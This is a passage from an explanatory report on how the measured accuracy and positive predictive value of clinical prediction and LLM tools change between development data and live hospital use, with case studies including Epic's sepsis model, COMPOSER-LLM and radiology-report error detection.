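Real patients often fall between clear non-cases and look-alikes. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, start with a continuous trait such as fasting blood glucose, where a true value of 7.0 mmol/L or more counts as diabetes. Every measurement has some error. An error of 0.3 mmol/L can push someone whose true level is 6.9 above the cut-off, but it doesn't change the classification of someone at 5 or 11. Most misclassified people are therefore close to the cut-off, so a test's accuracy depends on how many people are near it.

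Another source of error is that few markers are specific to one disease. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of B-type natriuretic peptide, a blood marker that helps doctors diagnose heart failure but can also rise in kidney failure. A patient with kidney failure can therefore test positive without having heart failure.

In one simulation, Usher-Smith and colleagues moved a whole population up or down the scale while leaving the cut-off in place. Moving everybody up has three effects:

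- More people are above the cut-off, so prevalence rises.
- The people above it are further above it on average, so the test misses fewer of them and sensitivity rises.
- The people still below it are closer to it on average, so the test wrongly flags more of them and specificity falls.

Sensitivity and specificity each varied by about 30 percentage points across the simulated populations, and the likelihood ratios varied tenfold. A hospital that takes on more complicated surgery might see a similar shift in its patients, with more infections, more severe infections, and more uninfected patients who have fevers and wounds that look inflamed.

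Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found a significant association between prevalence and either sensitivity or specificity. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point increase in prevalence. In one of the more striking examples, CT scans for blood clots in the lungs, estimated sensitivity rose from 69% to 98% and specificity fell from 97% to 58% between the study with the lowest prevalence (25%) and the one with the highest (82%).

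That review covered 416 studies and found no consistent trend in sensitivity. A later analysis of 6,909 accuracy studies from Cochrane reviews did find one when it compared the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence in each meta-analysis with the quarter with the lowest. In the high-prevalence quarter, the odds that a test detected a true case were 1.47 times as high, and the odds that it correctly ruled out a non-case were 0.47 times as high. For a tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity at low prevalence, those ratios would mean about 93% sensitivity and 90% specificity at high prevalence. Each change is modest, but together they would halve the positive likelihood ratio, from 18 to about 9.

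Because of this pattern, PPV sometimes drops less than it would if sensitivity and specificity stayed fixed. For example, a tool with 93% sensitivity and 90% specificity in a high-prevalence clinic would have a PPV of 16% at 2% prevalence if neither changed. If they shifted to 90% and 95% in the new population, as the pooled ratios suggest, PPV would be 27%. Specificity also rose in the abstract-screening experiment when the models moved from the balanced set to the full one.

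Prevalence alone cannot change sensitivity or specificity, because sensitivity is calculated only from cases and specificity only from non-cases. If they shift when prevalence does, something else must have changed too. Case mix is the obvious candidate, but errors in the reference standard can produce the same pattern. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated what happens when an LLM supplies the reference labels for evaluating another model. For example, if 1,000 of 10,000 scans show disease, an LLM that labels all 1,000 correctly but mislabels 10% of the healthy scans adds 900 false positives. A diagnostic model that never errs would then flag only 1,000 of the 1,900 scans labelled positive, so its measured sensitivity would be 53%.

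At 30% prevalence, the same arithmetic gives a measured sensitivity of 81%. The model's sensitivity appears to improve with prevalence, although its true sensitivity is always 100%. At 90% prevalence, a labelling LLM that misses 10% of diseased scans lowers the perfect model's measured specificity to 53%. The pooled studies cannot show how much of their trend comes from such labelling errors and how much from a real difference in patients.

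A third possible cause is that human readers change their threshold for calling an image abnormal based on what they saw in the preceding images, as junior doctors reading X-rays appear to do. An LLM that receives each chart in a separate call cannot do this, but one that receives several charts in a single prompt might.

### How curation removes the hard cases

The two pooled analyses left out case-control studies, in which researchers select people with and without the condition separately. The researchers choose the prevalence in those studies, so it doesn't indicate how ill the patients are. But enriched development sets are usually case-control samples. Specificity often rises when a tool moves from a natural high-prevalence population to a low-prevalence one, whereas both specificity and sensitivity often fall when it moves from a curated set to the ordinary flow of patients, because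 the curators have removed the hard cases from both groups.

UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a course text, explains that a case-control study tends to select people whose disease status is more clear-cut than in practice, because it does not begin with people whose status is unknown. The imaginary hospital's staff probably took their 100 infected charts from a list of confirmed infections. If they took the uninfected charts from patients who recovered uneventfully, the tool only had to distinguish patients who were clearly infected from patients who clearly were not. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of a pregnancy test evaluated at an antenatal clinic. Most of the women there are either definitely pregnant or friends and relatives who probably are not, and few are in the first days of pregnancy, when the test is most likely to fail.

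Usher-Smith and colleagues credit Ransohoff and Feinstein with first describing this problem, in 1978. Ransohoff and Feinstein wanted to know why so many diagnostic tests had been introduced with optimism and then proved worthless. One of their two main examples was carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood marker for cancer. They argued that a study can overestimate both sensitivity and specificity if it doesn't include a broad enough range of diseased and non-diseased patients.

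Later researchers estimated the size of the bias by comparing studies of the same test that had different designs. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a flag among people with the condition divided by the odds of a flag among people without it. For the imaginary hospital's tool, this is (90/10) / (15/285), or 171. In a 1999 analysis of 218 test evaluations, diagnostic odds ratios were three times as high in studies with a separate control group as in studies of ordinary clinical populations (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). In a 2006 analysis of 487 studies, the corresponding ratio was 4.9 for designs that compared severe cases with healthy controls. Only five studies had that design, and the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37, so the 1999 estimate is more useful.

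A threefold overestimate would be serious for the hospital. Its tool's true diagnostic odds ratio would be 57 instead of 171. If the whole error lay in specificity, true specificity would be 86%, and PPV at 2% prevalence would be 12% instead of the 27% that the formula promised. If the error were split evenly between the two odds, sensitivity would be 84%, specificity 92% and PPV 17%. (The threefold figure is an average across many kinds of test, none of them an LLM, so it gives only a rough idea of what to expect.)

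Usher-Smith and colleagues make a similar comparison using a hypothetical test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds. In the first evaluation, which uses 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic, sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. In the second, which uses the general population, sensitivity is 72% and specificity is 92%. A family doctor who expects 10% of patients to have a bacterial infection would calculate a PPV of 78% from the first evaluation and 50% from the second, even after adjusting both for that prevalence.

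Developers can also lose hard cases after they have drawn the sample. If two reviewers disagree about a chart, or the discharge summary is missing, developers may drop the chart and draw another. If the imaginary hospital had dropped all 63 look-alikes, it would have measured a specificity of 99% and predicted a PPV of 65% at 2% prevalence. The PPV in routine use would still have been 27%, because nobody drops the ambiguous charts there. The SCM Navigator team kept the charts they disagreed about and discussed them until they agreed on a label.

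Finding charts by keyword search can also leave out difficult cases. Searching old notes for "wound infection" quickly finds positive charts where a clinician wrote down the diagnosis, but misses the patient whose notes mention only a discharging wound and a new antibiotic. The explicit notes are also easier for an LLM to classify, so its measured sensitivity will be too high. The effect on specificity depends on how staff find the uninfected charts. Charts that never mention infection are easy to classify, but those that contain "no sign of wound infection" may be harder than average, and a set full of them could make specificity look worse than it is.

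The 2006 analysis suggests that casual sampling inflates estimates of accuracy. Diagnostic odds ratios were about 1.5 times as high in studies that did not enrol consecutive patients as in those that did, and about 1.6 times as high in studies that collected data retrospectively as in those that collected it prospectively. Most LLM development sets are retrospective, and many were not drawn from consecutive patients.

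Selection can also make a test look worse. In the same analysis, studies that enrolled patients based on a doctor's referral for the test reported diagnostic odds ratios half as high as studies that enrolled patients based on their symptoms. This is probably because doctors treat the most obvious cases without testing and don't refer people who are obviously well, so the patients who are tested are harder to diagnose.

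### Synthetic errors and real ones

When real positives are scarce, developers can create them, as Kim and colleagues did by inserting errors into radiology reports to test GPT-4. For *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025), Sun, Teichman and colleagues also used GPT-4 to write most of the reports. It produced 828 pairs of chest X-ray reports, with errors in one report of each pair, and a flawed version of each of 307 real reports. Half of the 2,270 reports were meant to contain errors. Some errors were contradictions, such as a finding described in the right lung but placed in the left lung in the conclusion. Others imitated faulty dictation, such as "chloral effusion" for "pleural effusion".

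The team fine-tuned the open model Llama-3-70B on about 80% of the reports and tested it on the rest. Its PPV was 83% to 91%, depending on the type of error, and its sensitivity was 64% to 76%.

They then ran the fine-tuned model and GPT-4 on 55,339 real reports on heart failure patients at a New York hospital. A report counted as flagged only if both models independently found the same type of error in it. That happened in 606 reports, or 1.1%. Two radiologists reviewed 200 of these flagged reports, 50 for each of four error types. Both radiologists confirmed the error in 99 reports (49.5%), and at least one confirmed it in 163 (81.5%).

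RSNA's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America, presents these results under the heading "LLM Performance Generalizes to Real-World Data". That is defensible on the 81.5% figure and hard to defend on the 49.5% one. The gap between them comes from 64 reports, nearly a third of the sample, where one radiologist saw an error and the other did not. The synthetic set had little room for such cases, because every report carried a label saying whether GPT-4 had been asked to insert an error. (Those labels were not perfect either. When two experts checked 198 synthetic reports, they agreed that the intended error was present in 95% of the left/right cases but only 63% of the negation cases.)

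Artificial errors do not explain the whole drop, because prevalence also fell, from one report in two to something far lower. Even if every flag not confirmed by both radiologists was false, the sample implies only about 300 false flags among more than 55,000 reports, a specificity above 99%. Errors were so rare that even this specificity left about half the flags unconfirmed. Requiring two models to agree presumably reduced false flags, whereas the test results came from a single fine-tuned model, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

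Synthetic positives are more likely to distort sensitivity. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their inserted errors may not capture the complexity of real ones. A model that has learned to detect "left lung" written in place of "right lung" may well miss a vaguer mistake. The radiologists reviewed only flagged reports, so nobody knows how many real errors were in the 54,733 reports that the models did not flag.

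### Sicker patients and more sepsis

Case mix differs between hospitals even when no one selects the patients. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that continually scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of the model by researchers at three US universities, covering more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients. For example, a cancer patient's fever and fast heartbeat may be caused by sepsis or by treatment.

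The model also did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common. If sensitivity and specificity had been the same everywhere, those hospitals would have had higher PPVs. But they may also have had the sickest patients without sepsis, and nine hospitals are too few to separate the effects of different hospital characteristics.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the model's second version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. They set each system's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, so sensitivity is the same in every row of the table.

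| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | Specificity | PPV | Median stay of patients without sepsis | Median scores per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 88% | 26% | 1.0 days | 83 |
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 83% | 13% | 0.7 days | 93 |
| Emory | 3.5% | 94% | 25% | 0.2 days | 16 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 96% | 20% | 0.2 days | 11 |

Sepsis was more than twice as common at Michigan as at MetroHealth, yet Michigan had the lower PPV, 13% against 20%. With MetroHealth's specificity, Michigan's PPV would have been about 39%. Oregon had nearly twice Emory's rate of sepsis but almost the same PPV. In both comparisons, the site with more sepsis had lower specificity, which cancelled or outweighed the effect of higher prevalence on PPV.

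The lengths of stay fit the explanation that sicker patients without sepsis are harder to classify. At Michigan and Oregon, both large academic referral centres, patients without sepsis stayed several times longer than at the other two systems, which suggests that more of them were seriously ill. But longer stays also create more chances for a false alarm, because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes and Wong and colleagues counted an encounter as flagged once any score crossed the threshold. The median Michigan patient had 93 scores and the median MetroHealth patient had 11. The published figures do not show how much of the difference in specificity comes from the number of scores and how much from the patients' conditions.

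An Epic spokesperson told Vaidya, a health technology journalist, that the current model has built-in localisation features designed to address variation between sites. All four health systems in the table had used these features to tune the model on their own past patients before switching it on, but specificity still ranged from 83% to 96%.

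## How live medical records differ from development records

A tool can receive a different record in use than it did in testing, even for the same patient. Suppose someone has bowel surgery at the imaginary hospital on a Monday, and the infection tool reads the patient's notes at 6 am on Friday. If the hospital's staff had put this patient in the development set, they would have exported the chart months later. That chart would have included Friday's ward-round note, the wound swab result, the discharge summary and any later corrections, none of which exist at 6 am on Friday.

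Some of these differences make the tool miss infections, and others make it flag uninfected patients. For a rare condition, the extra false positives lower PPV far more than the missed infections do.

### Notes that nobody has written yet

Unwritten notes mostly cause missed cases, because the evidence of infection is not yet in the record. Missing information can also cause false positives. If a patient had a fever overnight and the urine test that will explain it is still pending, the chart looks more like a wound infection at 6 am than it will at noon, once the result is in.

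The best measurements of this problem come from models that do not use LLMs. *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed demand* (Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) describes models that predict which patients at a London hospital trust will need intensive care after planned surgery. Booking and pre-assessment forms were 85% to 95% complete in the past records. When the team extracted live data every day for three weeks, the same forms were 45% to 55% complete. The table compares two models with the trust's existing method, which checks whether anyone has requested an intensive care bed. The live figures are for predictions made one day before surgery.

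| Method | PPV, past → live | Sensitivity, past → live |
|---|---|---|
| Bed request alone | 86% → 60% | 80% → 61% |
| Model with form data | 80% → 65% | 61% → 46% |
| Model without form data | 77% → 74% | 55% → 39% |

On past records, the bed request had the highest PPV and the model without form data had the lowest, but the order reversed on live data.

The model that never used form data lost just as much sensitivity, so missing forms do not explain the whole decline. Intensive care admissions were also less common in the live period (11.4% of patients, against 16.5%). Calculated from the published figures, the specificity of the model with form data stayed at about 97%. Lower prevalence alone would have reduced its PPV from 80% to about 72%, and lower sensitivity accounts for the rest of the drop. Only 81 of the live patients went to intensive care, so these estimates are rough.

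In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021), Ötles, Oh and colleagues separated the effects of changes in the data feed from those of changes in the patients. Their model predicts which inpatients at the University of Michigan will develop a *Clostridioides difficile* gut infection. They ran it on live data for a year, then ran it on the same year's records from the research warehouse, which receives data a day to a week late but in a more complete form. The patients and the model were the same both times, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the records.

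The AUROC was 0.767 on the live data and 0.783 on the re-extracted data. It had been 0.778 on warehouse data from the year before, so the later patients were no harder to classify. The live feed accounted for the whole drop from the previous year, although a difference this small could be due to chance. Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 77% differed between the live and re-extracted data at least once, and 20% differed on more than 1% of patient-days.

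PPV fell from 3.6% to 2.6% between the first year's warehouse data and the live year, even though the infection had become slightly more common. Staff acting on the live flags would have had to check about 38 patients to find one infection, instead of 28. Ötles and colleagues estimated the live feed's share of the AUROC loss but not of the PPV loss.

Developers can try to recreate the 6 am chart by keeping only entries with earlier timestamps, but this works only if the timestamps are right. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) warns that an extracted timestamp often differs from the time somebody entered the data, especially for staff observations and coded procedures. A column full of exact hours, such as 08:00, is a warning sign of this mismatch. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends reconstructing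 and freezing the information that was visible when the tool would have run.

Even when timestamps are correct, notes can contain indirect clues to the outcome. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) points out that notes can reflect decisions before anyone formally carries them out. For a tool that predicts discharge, *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) gives the example of discharge plans in earlier progress notes. If live notes contain the same clues equally early, PPV will not fall, although the tool may only be repeating what the doctors already know. PPV may fall if the tool moves to a ward where doctors record their plans later.

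### From the chart to the prompt

The LLM may not receive every note in a patient's record. Software usually selects notes by type, so if the hospital renames the "Surgery progress note" type, those notes may silently disappear from the prompt. Missing notes mostly cause missed cases.

Long records cause a similar problem when they exceed the text limit of the software or the model. If the software cuts the newest notes, the tool misses recent infections. If it cuts the oldest notes, it may remove the explanation for a current finding. For example, the tool may flag a harmless rash because the record of the patient's skin condition before surgery is missing.

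Headers and other metadata in live records tend to add false positives. Staff who build a development set may include only the body of each note, while the live system also sends the LLM titles, problem lists and order names. A heading such as "Surgical site infection checklist" puts the name of the condition into the chart of every patient who has the form. Missing metadata can also cause false positives, because without dates an LLM may mistake last year's wound infection for a current one.

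### Copied text, templates and abbreviations

Clinicians write little of the text in hospital notes from scratch. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) cites a study of 23,630 inpatient notes in which clinicians had typed 18% of the text and copied 46%, and the remaining 36% came from templates.

Copied text tends to add false positives when a tool looks for current conditions. "Wound infection, on antibiotics" may stay in the daily note for a week after the infection has cleared. Copying can also cause false negatives if a clinician keeps copying "wound clean and dry" after the wound has started to discharge. A development set of single notes, or of tidied-up discharge summaries, would contain less of this repetition than a live chart.

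The effect of a new template depends on its wording. A list of infection signs with empty tick boxes can look like a list of findings, which adds false positives. A default sentence such as "no signs of infection", which busy staff leave in place, hides real cases. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (2026) notes that templates, coding systems and clinical practice differ between sites and change over time, which can invalidate a model that did well on its own hospital's data.

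Abbreviations can have different meanings at different hospitals. "SSI" can mean surgical site infection or sliding-scale insulin, a way of adjusting insulin doses, so a tool tested where doctors use only the first meaning might wrongly flag diabetic patients elsewhere as having infections. An LLM can often infer the meaning from the surrounding text, but a bare medication list provides little context. Unrecognised local shorthand is more likely to cause missed cases than false positives.

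### Notes drafted by AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. If a hospital introduces scribes after building the development set for a clinical AI tool, the tool starts to receive notes with new kinds of errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations. Two AI models then tried to refute each suspected error. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% contained at least one suspected error that the models did not refute.

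Some of these errors could cause false positives. Two of the scribes produced physical examination findings for telephone consultations, where nobody could have examined the patient, so a patient's remark that a wound looks red could enter the record as a clinician's observation. Omissions, which Fox and colleagues found in 15.4% of notes, are more likely to cause missed cases.

The 31.3% figure depends heavily on how strictly the reviewers judge. Under different standards, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. The audit covered the scribes' drafts before any clinician had corrected them, and notes written by people contain errors too. The effect on PPV depends on how the errors in live notes differ from those in the development notes, and nobody has measured this difference for an infection tool.

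Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested how AI-written text affects an LLM that reads the record later. They inserted AI summaries of earlier notes into 300 hospital records from before the LLM era, then had other LLMs summarise each stay. The inserted text made these new summaries slightly worse. Copied human text and template text of the same length did little harm, which suggests that copied text in ordinary charts may be less of a problem than its volume implies. Rewording copied notes with an LLM did no harm, so the damage came from the content of the AI summaries, not their style.

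In a second experiment, the researchers added one possible but unconfirmed diagnosis to a passage in each record. When the diagnosis was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, the main LLM they tested repeated it in 24.6% of cases, nearly always as a possibility. It repeated unrelated diagnoses in 16.1% of cases. The test was imperfect because a clinician who checked 24 of the insertions judged only 14 to be truly unsupported by the record.

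It also measured summaries, not flags. Still, a classifier prompted to flag possible infections could easily turn such a phrase into a false positive. SCM Navigator has a rule of this kind and treats "Maybe" as a flag.

### A fall in accuracy on live cancer notes

In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an LLM system on past and live notes. The system looks for side effects of immune checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that can cause the immune system to attack healthy organs. For each of six side effects, such as inflammation of the lungs (pneumonitis) or liver, it determines whether a note describes a current or past event and how severe the event was. It also identifies whether the clinician blamed the drug (attribution) and how certain the clinician was.

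The team tuned the prompts on 26 notes, all from patients with pneumonitis, and tested the system on 263 other notes, where its F1 for detecting current events was 0.92. They then ran it for three months in silent deployment, on live data but without showing clinicians its output. Over 884 notes, its F1 was 0.72 for current events and 0.79 for past ones.

F1 combines PPV and sensitivity into one number, their harmonic mean:

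F1 = 2 × PPV × sens / (PPV + sens)

F1 is 1 when sensitivity and PPV are both perfect, and low when either is low. The imaginary hospital's tool has an F1 of 0.88 on its development set and 0.41 at 2% prevalence, with the same sensitivity and specificity. F1 therefore depends on prevalence, just as PPV does. Nor can a reader tell from F1 which kind of error has increased. A tool with 95% sensitivity and a PPV of 58% has an F1 of 0.72, and so does a tool with 58% sensitivity and a PPV of 95%.

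The 0.92 and 0.72 figures are not directly comparable because the first covers only whether a current event was present, while the second pools three kinds of label (severity grade, attribution and certainty), each reduced to two values.

The two scores may also have been calculated differently. Gallifant and colleagues got 0.92 by averaging the F1 for "present" with the F1 for "absent", but they do not mention doing so for the live result. When events are rare, the F1 for "absent" is usually close to 1, so including it raises the average. For example, a system that scored 0.85 on "present" and 0.99 on "absent" would average 0.92. If the live figure counts only "present", part of the apparent drop comes from the change in method.

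Some of the decline is probably real. On the past notes, attribution and certainty scored about as well as detection, so pooling the three scores would not by itself have lowered the result. On the live notes, attribution scored 0.77 and certainty 0.80. Pneumonitis, the only condition the team used to tune the prompts, fell from joint first of the six conditions on the past notes to last on the live notes.

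Gallifant and colleagues attribute the decline to newer note templates, a wider range of patients and symptoms, and differences in how clinicians document. These explanations are plausible, but the team did not test them separately. The frequency of side effects may also have changed, which would change F1 even if the system read notes as well as it did in development. The published live results do not include PPV, so readers cannot tell from them how many more of the system's flags were wrong.

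### A sepsis tool that kept its accuracy

COMPOSER-LLM, a sepsis prediction system at two emergency departments in San Diego, did about as well on live data as on past data. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, built it around an existing neural network, COMPOSER, which calculates a risk score every hour from vital signs, laboratory results and other structured data. The system works in four steps:

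- If the score is above 0.75, the system sends an alert without using the LLM. If it is below 0.5, the system does nothing.
- For scores in between, an LLM searches the patient's notes for specific signs, such as fever or low blood pressure.
- A separate calculation uses these signs to rank 19 conditions by likelihood, including severe sepsis and illnesses that resemble it.
- The system sends an alert if severe sepsis is among the top five and the LLM has found a suspicion of bacterial infection.

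The table shows results for three versions. The middle version uses the LLM's findings to estimate only the likelihood of sepsis, without ranking other illnesses.

| Version | Sensitivity, past → live | PPV, past → live |
|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER alone | 72.9% → 70.8% | 22.6% → 25.1% |
| With LLM, sepsis only | 72.1% → 70.5% | 31.9% → 36.3% |
| With LLM, 19 conditions (COMPOSER-LLM) | 72.1% → 70.8% | 52.9% → 58.2% |

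Several design choices may have protected the full system. The LLM answers only narrow questions about individual signs, and the calculation produces the diagnosis. When Shashikumar and colleagues asked the LLM directly whether the patient had sepsis, sensitivity was 34.4% and PPV was 35.1% on past data. The software also gives the LLM only the five passages most relevant to each sign, which limits the effect of long or repetitive charts. It asks each question three times and takes the majority answer.

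However, these choices cannot be the main reason accuracy held up, because COMPOSER alone held up equally well. The more likely reasons apply to all three versions. The past and live data came from the same two departments, less than a year apart, through the same kinds of data interface. The retrospective test also used only notes from before each prediction. Sepsis was slightly more common among the live patients (18.4% against 16.6%), which by itself would raise COMPOSER-LLM's PPV from 52.9% to about 56%.

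The team tested the simple, direct prompt only on past data, so nobody knows whether it would have been as stable in live use. The system could not run until at least one suitable note existed. Once live, it used unfinished notes, and this did not noticeably reduce its accuracy.

The scoring rules probably make COMPOSER-LLM look more accurate than a nurse would find it. For patients with sepsis, an alert counted as correct if severe sepsis ranked among the top five conditions, but for patients without sepsis, it counted as false only if severe sepsis ranked first. An alert for a patient without sepsis therefore did not count as a false positive if severe sepsis ranked third. The study also left out patients whose risk score never exceeded 0.5, so the sensitivity figures exclude any sepsis cases among them. The same rules applied to both periods, so the comparison between past and live data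 is more reliable than the individual figures.

### When notes help at one hospital and not another

How much a tool gains from reading notes can differ between hospitals. In *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction*, Liu, Brown and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which patients would return and be admitted within nine days of leaving the emergency department, which happened after about 1% of visits. At Weill Cornell in New York and Vanderbilt in Nashville, an LLM summarised each visit from the notes and structured data, then estimated the risk. The researchers left out discharge instructions to keep the LLM from seeing information from after the decision. The table compares the LLM's AUROC with those of simpler models.

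| Model | Weill Cornell | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Best LLM version | 0.746 | 0.789 |
| Logistic regression, structured data only | 0.691 | 0.799 |
| CatBoost (many combined decision trees), structured data only | 0.723 | 0.720 |
| CatBoost with notes added | 0.666 | 0.765 |

The LLM beat the best structured-data model at Weill Cornell but not at Vanderbilt. Liu, Brown and colleagues suggest that Vanderbilt's structured data already contain most of the useful information. The logistic regression results fit that explanation, but the CatBoost results do not. CatBoost did equally well at both sites on structured data, and adding notes helped it at Vanderbilt but hurt it at Weill Cornell.

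The two hospitals had also approved different commercial LLMs, so the difference may come partly from the models. When the researchers ran the same open model at both sites, it did not beat the best structured-data model at either. Vanderbilt's sample included only 106 return admissions, too few to rule out an advantage for either approach. A hospital considering an LLM because of Weill Cornell's gain would therefore need to test a structured-data model on its own patients before paying for the LLM.

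### Do LLMs escape distribution shift?

Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that the usual reason to expect performance to decline does not apply straightforwardly to LLMs. A conventional model learns its task from a particular group of patients and gets worse as patients and practices change from those it learned from. An LLM used to find wound infections at a hospital was never trained for that task. Its training data are vast and mostly unknown, and nearly every clinical task lies outside them, so there is no original population for the hospital's patients to drift away from.

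A prompted LLM avoids one source of shift because it has no weights fitted to local patients. The Michigan infection model's weights were fitted to admissions between 2013 and 2017, and they can become outdated as treatment changes. The LLM's advantage shrinks if developers fine-tune it or add local examples to the prompt. At Weill Cornell, for instance, the best version used past visits from the same hospital as examples.

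A hospital's estimate of PPV comes from its development set, not from the LLM's training data. If live patients or records differ from the development set, the estimate can be wrong no matter how the model learned. Kellogg and colleagues partly accept this, writing that prompts, changing knowledge and the setting of use still cause performance to vary, and that LLMs will behave differently across populations in ways that are hard to predict. Four of them, including Kellogg, also co-wrote the immunotherapy study, which attributes the decline it reports to such changes.

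Prompts are one way local data still shape an LLM tool. A developer who rewrites a prompt until it works on 26 notes has adapted it to those notes, even though the model has not changed.

Changes in the input also affect models that have had no local training. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, gave 200 radiology questions to 34 LLMs under six conditions, which differed mainly in the background information supplied. The conditions explained 43% of the variation in accuracy, and model family explained 9%. That comparison exaggerates the effect of ordinary changes in records, because in two conditions the models received explanations from clinicians who knew the correct answer. Adding one distracting sentence to those explanations, which is a fairer guide, lowered average accuracy from 94.1% to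 92.5% and raised the share of answers that could seriously harm a patient from 2.6% to 3.5%.

Prevalence affects PPV however a tool was built. The abstract-screening experiment also used LLMs without training them for the task, and their PPV still fell sharply once relevant papers were rare.

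## How the definition and timing of the outcome affect measured accuracy

Suppose reviewers at the imaginary hospital read the charts of all 670 patients the infection tool flagged out of 10,000. They agree that 180 had an infection, so the PPV is 27%. The hospital's coders, who assign diagnosis codes for billing, recorded an infection in only 110 of the 670, so using billing codes as the outcome gives a PPV of 16%. Surgeons often start antibiotics on suspicion and treated 240 of the 670 for a wound infection, so using treatment as the outcome gives 36%. In 120 of the 180 confirmed cases, the surgeon started treatment before the tool flagged the patient. If a flag counts as correct only when it comes before treatment, 60 flags were correct and the PPV is 9%.

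The tool's output is identical in all four calculations. The right calculation depends on how the hospital plans to use the flags. An infection-control team that reports to a regulator needs a complete list, including cases the surgeon already knew about. A team that wants patients treated sooner does not benefit from a flag that arrives after antibiotics have been started. PPV can therefore appear to change because the developers and the hospital judged flags by different standards, as happened at Stanford when SCM Navigator went live.

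### The Michigan test of Epic's sepsis model

Epic developed the first version of its sepsis model on data from 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model adds up weighted risk factors to score each hospital patient from 0 to 100, and updates the score every 15 minutes.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), they reported an AUROC of 0.63. With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Those counts are enough to fill in the two-by-two table:

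| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| **Not flagged** | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| **Total** | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity is 33%, specificity is 83% and prevalence is 6.6%. The formula then gives the PPV:

PPV = (0.33 × 0.066) / (0.33 × 0.066 + 0.17 × 0.934) = 0.022 / 0.181 = 0.12

(The researchers' summary rounds the prevalence to 7%, which would give 13%.)

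Low prevalence only partly explains this result. The model's positive likelihood ratio is 0.33 / 0.17, about 1.9, so a flag slightly less than doubles the odds of sepsis. The imaginary hospital's tool, with a ratio of 18, would have a PPV of 56% at the same prevalence.

### The dispute over when sepsis begins

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave two reasons for the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. Epic used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, although hospitals and departments bill differently. It also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model developed this way learns to identify the patients whom clinicians have recognised, at about the time they recognise them, and Singh pointed out that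 clinicians miss sepsis. MedCity News (2021) quoted a blunter version of the first criticism, that the model in effect predicts which patients hospitals will bill for sepsis.

The Michigan team instead counted patients as septic if they met surveillance criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if they had a sepsis diagnosis code together with two signs of body-wide inflammation and one sign of organ dysfunction within six hours. A diagnosis code alone was not enough. Singh thought the two sides disagreed about what sepsis is and when it starts, and he did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

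Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to miss as few cases as possible, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before deployment. A higher threshold would probably have raised the PPV, but it would also have reduced sensitivity below 33%. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the lower AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

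An Epic spokesperson made a better argument in TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, saying that clinicians recognise many septic patients unaided and that the model is for those they might miss. The Michigan team found that the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. These patients made up 22% of its correct flags, and some might have benefited greatly. But the model raised 6,971 flags to find them, or 38 for each patient.

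Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* also argues that the model identified more patients correctly, with fewer alerts, than an older set of inflammation criteria that a woman can meet simply by being in labour. This may well be true, but a model can perform better than a poor screening rule even if seven in eight of its alerts are false.

### Flags that arrive after treatment has begun

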